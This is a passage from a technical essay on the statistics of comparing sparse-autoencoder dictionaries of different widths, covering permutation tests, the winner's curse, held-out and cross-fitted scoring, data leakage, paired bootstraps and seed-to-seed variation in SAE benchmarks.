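Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2016), in *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging*, tested tail fitting on permuted maxima. Their real data were scans of 50 people with 231,259 points each, so the ratio of tests to samples resembled that of a wide dictionary and a small labelled set. Tail fitting gave results close to those of 50,000 permutations with about a hundredth of the work. In simulations, the FWER stayed at its intended level. They conclude that about 500 permutations give stable FWER-corrected results even without a fitted tail, but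 recommend more when computing resources allow.

The fit can give a p-value of exactly zero when $\xi$ is negative, because the fitted distribution then ends at $u - \beta/\xi$. For example, a threshold of $4.4\sigma$, a scale of $0.22\sigma$ and a shape of $-0.05$ put the end at $8.8\sigma$, or a correlation of 0.44 on 400 texts. A latent with a correlation of 0.6 would then get a p-value of zero. In simulations by Peschel and colleagues with a strong effect, 1,000 permutations and 50 observations per group, the standard fit gave zero in nearly half of the runs. Their method prevents this by forcing the fitted distribution to extend beyond the observed score. An older remedy, cubing the scores before fitting, removes most of the zeros but makes the p-values much too large.

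One way to check a Pareto fit is with an Anderson–Darling test, which is sensitive to misfit in the tails. Peschel and colleagues start with the top quarter of the permuted values and require at least 250 values in it, which takes about 1,000 shuffles. They raise the threshold until the test finds no clear departure from the Pareto form at three successive thresholds. If that never happens, they keep the ordinary permutation p-value.

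Another check is to fit the curve to half of the shuffles and use it to compute p-values for the maxima from the other half. These p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Accurate detection of shared genetic architecture from GWAS summary statistics* judged a related distribution by whether it gave evenly spread p-values on null data, and rejected an alternative that didn't. If the curve is fitted only to the tail, only the small p-values matter, so the check is whether about 1% of the maxima from the second half get a p-value below 0.01.

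None of these checks tests the fitted curve beyond the largest permuted maximum. With 1,000 shuffles, an estimate of $10^{-3}$ stays close to the data, but one of $10^{-8}$ depends almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape. Smooth curves are also unsuitable when the maxima take only a few values, as they do in the six-text example or when rare on-off latents supply most of them. Then it is better to report that the p-value is at most $1/(B+1)$.

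### Computing cost

The language model and the SAE run only once, because shuffling changes only the labels. Each shuffle multiplies $n$ labels by the activations of $N$ latents, so the number of multiplications for $B$ shuffles is proportional to $n \times N \times B$. For 10,000 texts, a million latents and 1,000 shuffles, this is about $10^{13}$. For correlations, shuffling doesn't change the means and standard deviations, so the whole calculation becomes one large matrix product.

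Sparsity greatly reduces the computation because only nonzero activations contribute to the product. If 100 latents are active per input, the number of multiplications falls to $n \times L0 \times B$, or $10^9$. Finding the maxima takes another $N \times B$ comparisons, also about $10^9$. If researchers pool activations over all the tokens of a text, more latents are nonzero and the reduction is smaller.

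Single-step maxT needs to store only $B$ maxima, while the step-down version also needs a counter for each latent. To update the counters after a shuffle, the researcher goes through the latents from the lowest real score to the highest and keeps a running maximum, without having to repeat any shuffle.

With minP, researchers can skip some latents. If ten of 100 texts are French, a latent that fires on only two of the 100 can't have a p-value below 0.009 under any permutation of the labels. *Network-guided search for genetic heterogeneity between gene pairs* describes Westfall–Young light, an algorithm that, before permuting, drops candidates that can't reach significance.

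### Significant latents in dictionaries of different widths

The maxT test corrects for width automatically, because it takes the maximum over the same $N$ latents in each shuffle as in the real analysis. A wider dictionary produces higher null maxima, which raise its cut-off. Shuffling also preserves the dictionary's firing rates, duplicated latents and dead latents, which would otherwise need separate corrections.

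The permutation test gives a valid p-value within each dictionary, but this p-value doesn't measure which dictionary is better. Suppose two dictionaries contain the same French latent, with a correlation of 0.25 on 400 texts, and all other latents are null and independent. The latent's adjusted p-value is about 0.005 in a dictionary of 16,384 latents and about 0.26 in one of 1,048,576. It is therefore significant only in the smaller dictionary, although it is equally good in both.

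Two significant results also don't show which width is better. If the best latents have correlations of 0.60 and 0.63 on 400 texts, 999 shuffles would give both the lowest possible p-value, 0.001. That is strong evidence against chance as the explanation for either correlation. But the gap of 0.03 is about the standard error of a single correlation of this size, and neither test measures how reliable the gap is.

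Shuffling the labels and recording the difference between the two maxima does not solve this. On 400 texts, the shuffled difference between these widths would average about 0.04, which is the difference to expect when neither dictionary has a French latent. The relevant null hypothesis is that both have equally good ones. If both contain the same strong latent, the expected difference is close to zero, so a wider dictionary that really was better by 0.03 would look no better than chance when compared with the shuffled average. No shuffle of the labels can produce the right null, because every shuffle destroys the links between latents and labels that the researcher wants to compare.

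## Choosing a latent on one part of the data and scoring it on another

A permutation test can show that a latent's link to a concept is real, but it doesn't estimate how strong the link is. The best-latent score overestimates that strength on average. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the latent on one set of labelled texts and scoring it on another.

### The winner's curse

As before, a latent's score $s_j$ is its true score $\theta_j$ plus noise. A latent that comes first out of thousands usually had favourable noise. The noise is different on new texts, so the latent's score tends to fall, which is known as the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes the same bias in studies that report the most successful of several treatments or the best of several machine-learning models.

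Let $J$ be the latent with the highest measured score $M$, and let $\theta_*$ be the highest true score in the dictionary. The truly best latent is one of the candidates, so $M$ is at least that latent's measured score, which averages $\theta_*$, and therefore $E[M] \ge \theta_*$. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that the two are equal only if a truly best candidate always has the highest measured score. The chosen latent's true score $\theta_J$ is at most $\theta_*$, so on average $M$ overestimates $\theta_J$ by at least as much as it overestimates $\theta_*$.

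In one of van Hasselt's simulations, 1,000 web advertisements each have 100 visitors and a true click rate of 50%. On average, the highest observed rate was more than 15 percentage points too high. The Gaussian formula gives 16 points, since the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points and the expected maximum of 1,000 scores is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.

### An unbiased score for the chosen latent

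Suppose a researcher splits the labelled texts into two independent parts, $A$ and $B$, chooses latent $J$ on $A$, and computes its score $s_J^B$ on $B$. Then

$$E\big[s_J^B \mid A\big] = \theta_J$$

Once we have chosen $J$ using $A$, it is a fixed latent. The noise in $B$ didn't affect the choice, so it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. The formula holds only if the score is unbiased for a latent fixed in advance. Correlations and F1 scores are slightly biased in small samples, but this bias doesn't grow with the number of latents searched.

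Testing the held-out score is also simple, because only one latent is tested. With 400 texts in $B$, a correlation of 0.08 is significant at the 5% level for a dictionary of any width. Under maxT, the threshold for 65,536 independent latents would be about 0.24.

### A wide dictionary that wins in-sample and loses held-out

In this constructed example, a narrow dictionary has 4,096 latents and a wide one has 1,048,576. Each contains one real latent for French, with a true correlation of 0.30 in the narrow dictionary and 0.35 in the wide one. The other latents are unrelated to French. The noise in the measured correlations is independent and Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of texts used to choose the latent. The in-sample score comes from those texts and the held-out score from new ones. All scores are averages over repeated searches.

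| Texts used to choose | Real latent chosen, narrow | Real latent chosen, wide | In-sample, narrow | In-sample, wide | Held-out, narrow | Held-out, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28% | 9% | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 72% | 53% | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 99% | 98% | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 800 | 100% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

With 100 texts, the wide dictionary scores 0.11 higher than the narrow one in-sample and 0.05 lower on held-out data. The in-sample lead is mostly luck, as it was in the earlier example with equally good latents. The held-out result is also misleading, because the wide dictionary contains the better latent. It scores lower there because it also contains 256 times as many unrelated latents, and one of them outscores the real latent in 91% of searches. With 400 texts, this rarely happens, and the wide dictionary scores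 higher on held-out data too.

The held-out score is still correct for the latent that the search chose. An unrelated latent really does have a true correlation of zero.

### The best latent present and the best latent findable

The example separates two quantities. The best latent present has the true score $\theta_*$, which depends only on the dictionary and the concept. The best latent findable with $n$ labels has the expected true score $E[\theta_{J(n)}]$, where $J(n)$ is the latent chosen on $n$ labelled texts. The difference is the selection penalty:

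$$\theta_* - E[\theta_{J(n)}]$$

For the wide dictionary, the penalty falls from 0.32 with 100 texts to 0.16 with 200 and 0.01 with 400. For the narrow one, it falls from 0.22 to 0.08 and then to almost nothing. The narrow dictionary is better for someone who has 100 labels and needs a French detector, because what matters to them is the latent they can find with those labels. But whether widening a dictionary produces better latents depends on the best latent each dictionary contains.

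If $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard Gaussian scores, the search finds a single real latent about 95% of the time when

$$n \approx \left(\frac{m_N + 1.7}{\theta_*}\right)^2$$

For a true correlation of 0.3, this is about 320 labelled texts with 4,096 latents and 480 with a million. For a true correlation of 0.1, it is about 2,800 and 4,300. Widening the dictionary 256-fold therefore requires about 50% more labels, while a concept with a third of the correlation requires about nine times as many.

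The penalty is smaller when the latents that the search picks instead of the best one are nearly as good. If a dictionary has twenty French latents with the same true score, it doesn't matter which of them the search picks. Van Hasselt proves that a held-out score underestimates $\theta_*$ on average if and only if the search has some chance of picking a candidate that isn't among the best.

Van Hasselt explains, citing earlier proofs, that no estimator is unbiased for $\theta_*$ in general. The in-sample score is too high on average and the held-out score too low, and either can have the larger error. In the first three rows of the table, the in-sample score is closer to the best latent present. But a researcher couldn't rely on this, because 0.49 is also the chance floor for the wide dictionary with 100 texts. Van Hasselt suggests computing both estimates, since they are more likely to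 be accurate when they agree. In the example, they agree by the time there are 400 texts.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, distinguishes a global winner's curse, a selected winner's curse and regret, and finds that the best correction depends on which of them matters to the decision-maker. For latents, the global winner's curse is $M - \theta_*$, the selected winner's curse is $M - \theta_J$, and regret is $\theta_* - \theta_J$. For the wide dictionary with 100 texts, these average 0.14, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. Held-out scoring removes the selected winner's curse but not the regret.

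Splitting is also a weak way to decide whether a dictionary contains any latent for a concept. With 400 labelled texts and 65,536 latents, only one of which truly correlates with the concept (at 0.3), a maxT permutation test on all the texts detects that latent about 88% of the time. Choosing a latent on 200 texts and testing it on the other 200 detects it only 48% of the time. When labels are scarce, it is better to use a permutation test to decide whether such a latent exists, and a split to estimate its score.

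### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting reduces the waste by using every text for both purposes, though never for the same choice. The researcher divides the texts into $K$ folds, chooses a latent $J_k$ on all folds except fold $k$, scores it on fold $k$, and averages the results:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{CF}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s^{(k)}_{J_k}$$

Each term is an unbiased estimate of the true score of its own $J_k$, so the average is an unbiased estimate of the chosen latents' average true score. If every fold chooses the same latent, the average estimates that latent's true score. If the folds choose different latents, the average describes the search procedure rather than any particular latent, and the disagreement is a sign that there are too few labels.

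Van Hasselt also analyses the reverse scheme, which chooses on one fold and scores on all the others. The next table applies both schemes to the earlier example of 400 texts and 65,536 latents.

| Scheme | Texts used for each choice | Average cross-fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| Two folds | 200 | 0.14 |
| Five folds, choose on four | 320 | 0.26 |
| Ten folds, choose on nine | 360 | 0.27 |
| Five folds, choose on one | 80 | 0.02 |

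The reverse scheme does badly here because 80 texts are too few to find the real latent. It was often more accurate in van Hasselt's simulations of advertisements, because its score is less noisy and a poor choice makes little difference when many candidates are about equally good. A poor choice matters much more in a search for one real latent among thousands of unrelated ones, so most of the data should go towards choosing.

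Researchers usually choose their final latent using all the texts. This choice uses more data than the choice of any $J_k$, so the cross-fitted score tends to slightly underestimate how well the final latent performs.

Some corrections don't rely on a plain split. Zrnic and Fithian's method gives valid uncertainty estimates for the winner under any dependence between candidates, and it adapts to how severe the selection bias is. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add randomness to the selection step and then correct for the selection. One intended use is estimating the importance of a model's most predictive features. Both methods address overoptimism about the winner's score, but if the wrong latent was chosen, neither identifies the right one.

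### Single-latent probing in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues score latents on held-out texts in SAEBench's probing test, which covers 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. For each task, they average every latent's activations over the tokens of each text, pick the top latent by the difference in means described earlier, train a logistic classifier on it, and measure the classifier's performance on held-out texts. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts.

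The classifier's training and test data are therefore separate. The paper doesn't specify whether the ranking uses only the training texts, although it does specify this for another metric. Using all 5,000 texts would matter only for very weak concepts, because the best of 65,536 unrelated latents would then have an average correlation of about 0.06 with the labels on the test texts, instead of zero.

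The researchers trained seven SAE designs on the same 500 million tokens at each of the benchmark's three widths. The table summarises the trends as width increases from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Absorption occurs when a latent fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific latent covers them. Spurious correlation removal measures how well deleting a few latents removes an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a profession classifier.

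| Measure | Matryoshka, as width grows | Other designs, as width grows |
|---|---|---|
| Single-latent probing | Small differences | Small differences |
| Automated interpretability | Generally rises | Generally rises |
| Reconstruction | Generally improves | Generally improves |
| Absorption | Slightly worse | Worse |
| Spurious correlation removal | Generally improves | Worse for most |

Probing scores varied little across designs, widths and sparsities, though all the SAEs did clearly better than single coordinates of the model's activations, which scored 0.65. At the largest width, Matryoshka SAEs did best for L0 between about 40 and 200, but ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the highest scores overall. The effect of width also depends on the layer. Karvonen and colleagues found that wider Gemma Scope SAEs were strictly worse at probing in layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, while the results in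 layer 19 were mixed.

The selection penalty probably explains little of this. With 4,000 texts, the best unrelated latent reaches a correlation of about 0.07 in an autoencoder with 65,536 latents and 0.08 in one with a million, so it would be chosen over a related latent only if that latent's correlation were also very weak.

The ranking rule could cause a different kind of loss. Suppose one latent averages 10 on French texts and 8 on others, with a standard deviation of 10, while a second is always 1 on French texts and 0 on others. Only the second separates the languages, but the rule picks the first, even with unlimited labeled data, because its difference in means is larger. Karvonen and colleagues chose the rule because earlier work had found that it performs about as well as more complex ones. Where it fails, ranking latents by the score used in the test would help.

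### Width on Gemma-2-9B

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* separates its data more clearly and covers a larger range of widths. The researchers used 113 yes-or-no datasets and Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They ranked latents on up to 1,024 training prompts, trained a classifier on the top $k$, and used validation data to set its regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The final score is the classifier's AUC on a separate test set with at least 100 examples, and 1,945 on average. AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

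Width made almost no difference to test AUC between 16,000 latents and about a million. Smaller dictionaries were slightly better when averaged over datasets, values of $k$ and sparsities. A higher L0 and a larger $k$ both improved test AUC.

This is good evidence that a wider dictionary is not generally more useful for classification, but weaker evidence about the best latent, because the average includes classifiers with many latents. Such classifiers can give little weight to a latent that scored well by chance, and can combine several partial detectors of a concept. The average could also be flat because the wide dictionary has a better latent but a larger selection penalty cancels the gain. With 1,024 prompts, the best of a million unrelated latents reaches a correlation of about 0.15, so the penalty could matter for the harder datasets. Varying both width and the number of training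 prompts could separate the two effects. The researchers varied the number of prompts from 2 to 1,024, but they used those results to compare SAE classifiers with other kinds, not to compare widths.

### How test data leaks into the choice

Splitting the data prevents selection bias only from choices made without looking at the test part. Even if researchers choose the latent on separate data, choosing a threshold, layer, sparsity or dictionary by its test score brings back the winner's curse. For example, if ten dictionaries have equally good latents and independent noise on 400 test texts, the highest of their ten held-out correlations will be too high by about 0.08 on average. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the data into three parts, choosing the latent on the first, making the remaining choices on the second, and using the third only once.

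*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* follows this rule in its main comparison, choosing classifiers by validation AUC. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Subhash and Josh report that SAE classifiers had appeared to win on some very noisy datasets when the researchers took the highest test AUC. When the researchers chose by validation AUC instead, they could no longer reliably pick the better method, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably due to chance.

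The paper reports slight test-set leakage, because test AUC influenced which values of $k$ and which SAEs it used in later experiments. The trends behind those choices came from many datasets, so the effect should be small. Its comparison of SAE designs has a similar weakness, because it reports each design's highest average test AUC over several sparsities. SAE Bench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders* recommends comparing designs across a range of sparsities, which removes the need to pick the best one.

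Near-duplicate texts can leak information between the two parts of the data even when every choice is made without the held-out part. If half of the held-out texts are copies of texts used to choose the latent, an unrelated latent with an in-sample correlation of 0.43 will still score about 0.21 held-out. Boilerplate has a similar effect. Karvonen and colleagues drop the first 150 characters of each GitHub file as a crude way to avoid licence headers, which can be almost identical in thousands of files. Researchers should remove duplicates before splitting and keep all text from one document, author or prompt template in the same part. Training the SAE on the test texts is much less of a concern because it uses no labels.

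A clean split also doesn't reveal a flaw that both parts share. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a single latent identified each of three news topics with a test AUC of about 0.99, apparently by responding to the length of the text. Another latent separated human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82 because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. Both latents would score just as well on new texts from the same datasets. Only a different kind of data would reveal the problem. For example, a latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English test texts, but 0.64 when the researchers translated them into French.

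## Putting different widths on one scale

Held-out scoring removes the part of the best latent's score that comes from lucky selection, and is one way to make a narrow and a wide dictionary comparable. Others use the chance floor, the null distribution or a smaller set of latents. These methods measure different things and can rank the two dictionaries differently on the same data.

### One data set, two widths

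This constructed example compares a narrow dictionary of 4,096 latents with a wide one of 1,048,576. The researcher uses 400 labelled texts for the search and another 400 for held-out scoring. As before, each score is a correlation plus independent Gaussian noise, here with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each dictionary has at most one latent truly linked to each of four concepts. Both have equally good latents for French, the wide dictionary has a better one for legal text, both have the same weak latent for sarcasm, and neither has one for rhyme.

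Each cell gives the narrow dictionary's value followed by the wide one's, both averaged over repeated searches. The p-values are for the average best score and come from 999 shuffles. The last column gives the wide dictionary's advantage, averaged over the four concepts.

| Measure | French | Legal text | Sarcasm | Rhyme | Wide minus narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True correlation of the best latent | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0 / 0 | +0.025 |
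| Best-latent score | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.21 / 0.25 | 0.18 / 0.24 | +0.050 |
| Excess over the chance floor | 0.42 / 0.36 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.03 / 0.01 | 0 / 0 | −0.013 |
| Excess in null standard deviations | 26 / 29 | 7.4 / 12.6 | 2.0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 | +1.6 |
| Adjusted p-value | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.04 / 0.28 | 0.44 / 0.44 | |
| Expected best of 4,096 random latents | 0.60 / 0.18 | 0.30 / 0.18 | 0.21 / 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.18 | −0.14 |
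| Held-out score | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.13 / 0.04 | 0 / 0 | +0.004 |

The uncorrected scores double the wide dictionary's true advantage. Subtracting the floor reverses it.

**Subtracting the chance floor.** Subtracting each SAE's floor (0.18 and 0.24) from its best score estimates how much better the search did than a search among unrelated latents. This works for rhyme, where both best scores come from unrelated latents. For French, the best score comes from a real French latent and chance adds almost nothing, so the subtraction corrects for a bias that isn't there. It makes two identical latents look 0.06 apart and shrinks the real advantage for legal text from 0.10 to 0.04. The corrected scores of Klotz and colleagues may have the same problem for any attribute that their SAEs match well.

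Subtracting only the bias expected for a latent of the given strength would be better, but that strength is unknown, and near the floor it can hardly be estimated from the best score. In the wide dictionary, the average best score is 0.244 with no real latent and 0.249 with one whose true correlation is 0.20, while the score varies by chance by about 0.012 from one sample to the next.

Scores with an upper limit are also harder to compare across widths. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gave a Gemma Scope dictionary random weights and tuned its threshold to keep the same L0. Probes on five of its latents reached an accuracy of 0.744, compared with 0.858 for the trained dictionary. Even a perfect dictionary could therefore score only 0.256 above the random one, and if the random score were higher at a larger width, the possible gain would be smaller.

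Dividing the excess by the standard deviation of the best null score puts it in units of chance variation, which is useful for judging how surprising a score is. But the best null score varies less in a wide dictionary. Its standard deviation is 0.016 in the narrow dictionary and 0.012 in the wide one, so the same French latent gets 26 in the narrow dictionary and 29 in the wide one, even after the larger subtraction. The result also depends on the number of texts. With four times as many, the narrow dictionary's 26 would become about 63.

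The spread has to be calculated across the whole set of shuffles. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did not divide by each latent's spread within a single labelling, because doing so made random labels look stronger than the real ones. They instead report that the observed maximum is 22 times the null average. That ratio also grows with sample size, because the null average shrinks towards zero.

**Converting to a null quantile.** The share of shuffles whose best score is at least as high as the observed one is the adjusted p-value from the maxT test. It measures the evidence that a dictionary has any linked latent. For rhyme, it is similar for both dictionaries, as it should be. For French and legal text, it reaches its lower limit in both, so it can't rank them. It also depends on the amount of data as well as the strength of the link. If the best latent in the narrow dictionary has a measured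 correlation of 0.20, the p-value is about 0.12 with 400 texts and about 0.00003 with 800.

**Drawing equal numbers of latents.** Another approach gives both dictionaries the same number of tries. The researcher draws $m$ latents at random from the wide dictionary, records the best score, and averages over many draws. There is no need to make the draws, because the average has an exact formula. If $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge s_{(N)}$ are the scores in order, the expected maximum of $m$ latents drawn without replacement is

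$$E[M_m] = \sum_{k=1}^{N-m+1} s_{(k)}\, \frac{\binom{N-k}{m-1}}{\binom{N}{m}}$$

The $k$-th best latent is the maximum when the draw includes it and takes the other $m-1$ latents from the $N-k$ below it. For the five F1 scores in the first section's table and $m = 2$, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the expected maximum is 0.54. In a large dictionary the binomials are too big to compute directly, but the first weight is $m/N$ and each later one follows from the one before:

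$$w_{k+1} = w_k\, \frac{N-k-m+1}{N-k}$$

Subsampling removes the advantage of the longer search, as the rhyme column shows, but it also removes most of what the wide dictionary learned. A random draw of 4,096 latents from 1,048,576 has a 1/256 chance of including the one French latent, so the expected score falls from 0.60 to 0.18. The wide dictionary would need about 177 equally good French latents for an even chance of keeping one. Subsampling therefore estimates what $m$ random latents from the wide dictionary would offer, which matters to someone who can inspect only $m$ of them. It does not estimate what an SAE with $m$ latents would have learned, because the concepts a narrow SAE learns in training are not chosen at random. It also doesn't equalise firing rates, so a rare latent from the wide dictionary can still have a heavier null tail than a latent from the narrow one.

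The held-out scores are correct for French, legal text and rhyme. For sarcasm they are too low in both dictionaries, and lower in the wide one, because the search found the real latent 64% of the time among 4,096 candidates but only 20% of the time among a million. The scores therefore compare the best latents that can be found with 400 labels, not the best ones present. With 1,600 texts for the search, the held-out averages would be 0.275 and 0.300, which match the true values.

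Held-out scores with a large search set are therefore the best of these measures for supporting a claim about width, and the adjusted p-value also helps identify concepts that neither dictionary represents. No published study appears to have applied all the corrections to a series of SAE widths. Klotz and colleagues come closest, having applied subtraction at six widths.

### Testing the difference

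Two held-out scores are rarely exactly equal, so the researcher needs to know how large a difference the choice of texts alone could produce. Shuffling the labels can't measure this, because it tests the hypothesis that neither dictionary has any link to the concept, and the researcher needs to test the hypothesis that both have equally good latents.

A paired bootstrap over documents simulates drawing new documents by resampling the existing ones. It works because it preserves the links between latents and labels.

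1. Choose one latent from each dictionary on the search texts, and don't change the choice afterwards.
2. From the $D$ held-out documents, draw $D$ with replacement, keeping all the tokens of a document together.
3. Score both latents on this same draw and record the difference $\Delta^{(b)} = s_W^{(b)} - s_N^{(b)}$.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

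If the range excludes zero, the choice of documents would not easily explain the difference between these two latents. Using the same draw for both matters because two French latents tend to make mistakes on the same texts. Suppose their correlations on 400 held-out texts are 0.60 and 0.63, with standard errors of 0.032 and 0.030. The standard error of the difference would be 0.044 if the researcher scored them on separate samples, but 0.020 if they share the texts and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. With shared texts, detecting a true difference of 0.03 with 80% probability takes about 1,360 texts instead of 6,700.

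Bootstrapping the best-latent score itself, by resampling the texts and searching the whole dictionary again each time, fails badly when most latents are unrelated to the concept. Each unrelated latent already has a chance score from the original sample, with standard deviation $\sigma$. That score acts as the latent's true value in the bootstrap, and resampling adds new noise of about the same size, so the resampled scores have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. For rhyme, the wide dictionary's best score would average 0.34 across bootstrap samples, compared with 0.24 on the real data. The 95% range would run from roughly 0.32 to 0.38, which excludes both the observed score and the true value of zero. The narrow dictionary's best score would rise from 0.18 to an average of 0.26, so the difference between the widths would grow too.

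The paired bootstrap avoids this by never repeating the search, so its range applies only to the two chosen latents. The range does not account for the other latents that different search texts might have selected or that a new training run might have produced.

### One trained SAE per width is a sample of one

Two SAE training runs that differ only in their seed, which sets the random initial weights, learn partly different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, count two latents from different runs as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both pair them, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this rule, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an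 SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any other run.

Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they added latents to SAEs on the same model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found no such general rule in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They called a latent stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it appeared in at most 5%.

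| Model and layer | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% | 39% | 22% | 9% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48% | 43% | 3% | 4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% | 32% | 6% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 56% | 48% | 1% | 2% |

Their matching rule takes the best cosine over the whole of the other dictionary, so the match score also grows with that dictionary's width. Chance can't explain the results, though, because a cosine of 0.7 is about 19 standard deviations above the mean for random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

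The design of an SAE matters as well as its width. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared dictionaries trained from different seeds at an L0 of about 32 and found an average matched similarity of 0.82 for ReLU and 0.78 for TopK. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU more stable.

An SAE that is missing a latent may still represent the concept. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different runs span similar subspaces. A probe on several latents could therefore still detect the concept, even if the best single latent is good in one run and poor in the next. Unstable latents also fired less often on average, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the problem is probably worst for rare concepts. Latents that match closely in direction can still affect the model differently. When Li removed matched latents from SAEs with different seeds, between 54 and 356 of 512 pairs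 passed a test for having the same effect on the output, depending on the model, layer and width.

Average benchmark scores can change less with the amount of training data than the latents behind them do. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports that one kind of SAE on Gemma-2-2B shared only 2% of its latents with a reference SAE when trained on 5 million tokens, and 29% when trained on 50 million. The reference SAE was trained on 500 million. Single-latent probing scores barely changed over the same range, and SAEs trained on less data sometimes scored higher. Researchers who want to attribute a change in particular latents to width should therefore train both widths on the same data. Probing averages are less sensitive to differences in training data.

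### Noise in the benchmark and noise in training

Chanin separated two kinds of noise. The benchmark gives slightly different scores when it evaluates the same SAE with a new random seed, and retraining the SAE also changes the scores.

To measure the first, Chanin scored published Gemma Scope SAEs five times each. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs evaluated once each must differ by about $3.93\,s$ before the difference is significant at the 5% level. With $S$ evaluations of each, the threshold is

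$$t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$$

where $t$ is the critical value of the t-distribution. This comes to about $2.3\,s$ for three evaluations and $1.5\,s$ for five. (Chanin's text gives lower figures, $1.6\,s$ and $1.0\,s$, which don't follow from the formula.)

| Single-latent probing | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents | Threshold, one evaluation each |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench's five datasets | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
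| 113 datasets from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.004 |

On the five datasets, the narrower SAE is better by 0.034, just short of the threshold for single evaluations. With five evaluations of each SAE, the threshold drops to 0.013, so the difference between these two SAEs is clearly real. On the larger collection, the difference disappears. Neither row is strong evidence about width in general, because there is only one SAE at each width and the two also had different amounts of training. Gemma Scope can't provide SAEs that differ only in seed, because Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same seed for all of its SAEs.

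For the second kind of noise, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and scored them at nine points in training. All had 32,768 latents and differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. For single-latent probing on the five datasets, the choice of variant accounted for 5% of the variance, the seed for 71%, and changes during training for the rest. A different variant won on each seed, but this isn't strong evidence, since winners picked at random would all differ 38% of the time. However, averaging three seeds leaves about a third of the seed variance in each variant's mean, so seed noise alone would have given the variants a share well above 5%. The experiment therefore found no sign that the variants differ on this metric. With the 113 datasets, variants accounted for 27% and seeds for 8%. A large difference in width may well have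 a bigger effect than these small design changes, but we can't check this with one SAE per width.

### How many runs and concepts

Suppose a researcher trains $S$ SAEs at each of two widths and scores each on $K$ concepts. If the concepts are independent, the variance of the average difference is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat D) = \frac{2\tau^2}{S} + \frac{2\eta^2}{SK} + \frac{\omega^2}{K}$$

Here $\tau$ is how much a whole dictionary's average quality varies from seed to seed, $\eta$ is how much its score on one concept varies beyond that, and $\omega$ is how much the true effect of width differs between concepts. Adding concepts reduces the $\eta$ and $\omega$ terms, but only more training runs reduce the $\tau$ term. The constructed table uses $\tau = 0.01$, $\eta = 0.10$ and $\omega = 0.05$. Its last column gives the true difference that a test at the 5% level would detect with 80% probability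 if these three values were known.

| Runs per width | Concepts | Standard error | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.069 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.021 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.037 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.03 |

With one run, the researcher can't estimate $\tau$ and so can't compute the standard error. Three runs give only a poor estimate. About five runs per width and a hundred concepts seem a reasonable minimum for a claim about average differences of a few hundredths.

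Claims about a single concept need many more runs. If 70% of runs at each width produce a good latent for sarcasm, comparing one run at each width will show a difference 42% of the time, equally often in each direction. With five runs, the estimated percentage has a standard error of about 20 points, and halving that error takes 20 runs.

### Averages, quantiles and shares in place of the maximum

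Many interpretability scores measure how well a description predicts where a latent fires, without using a labelled concept. Researchers then have to combine the scores of thousands of latents into one number, which they can do without taking the maximum.

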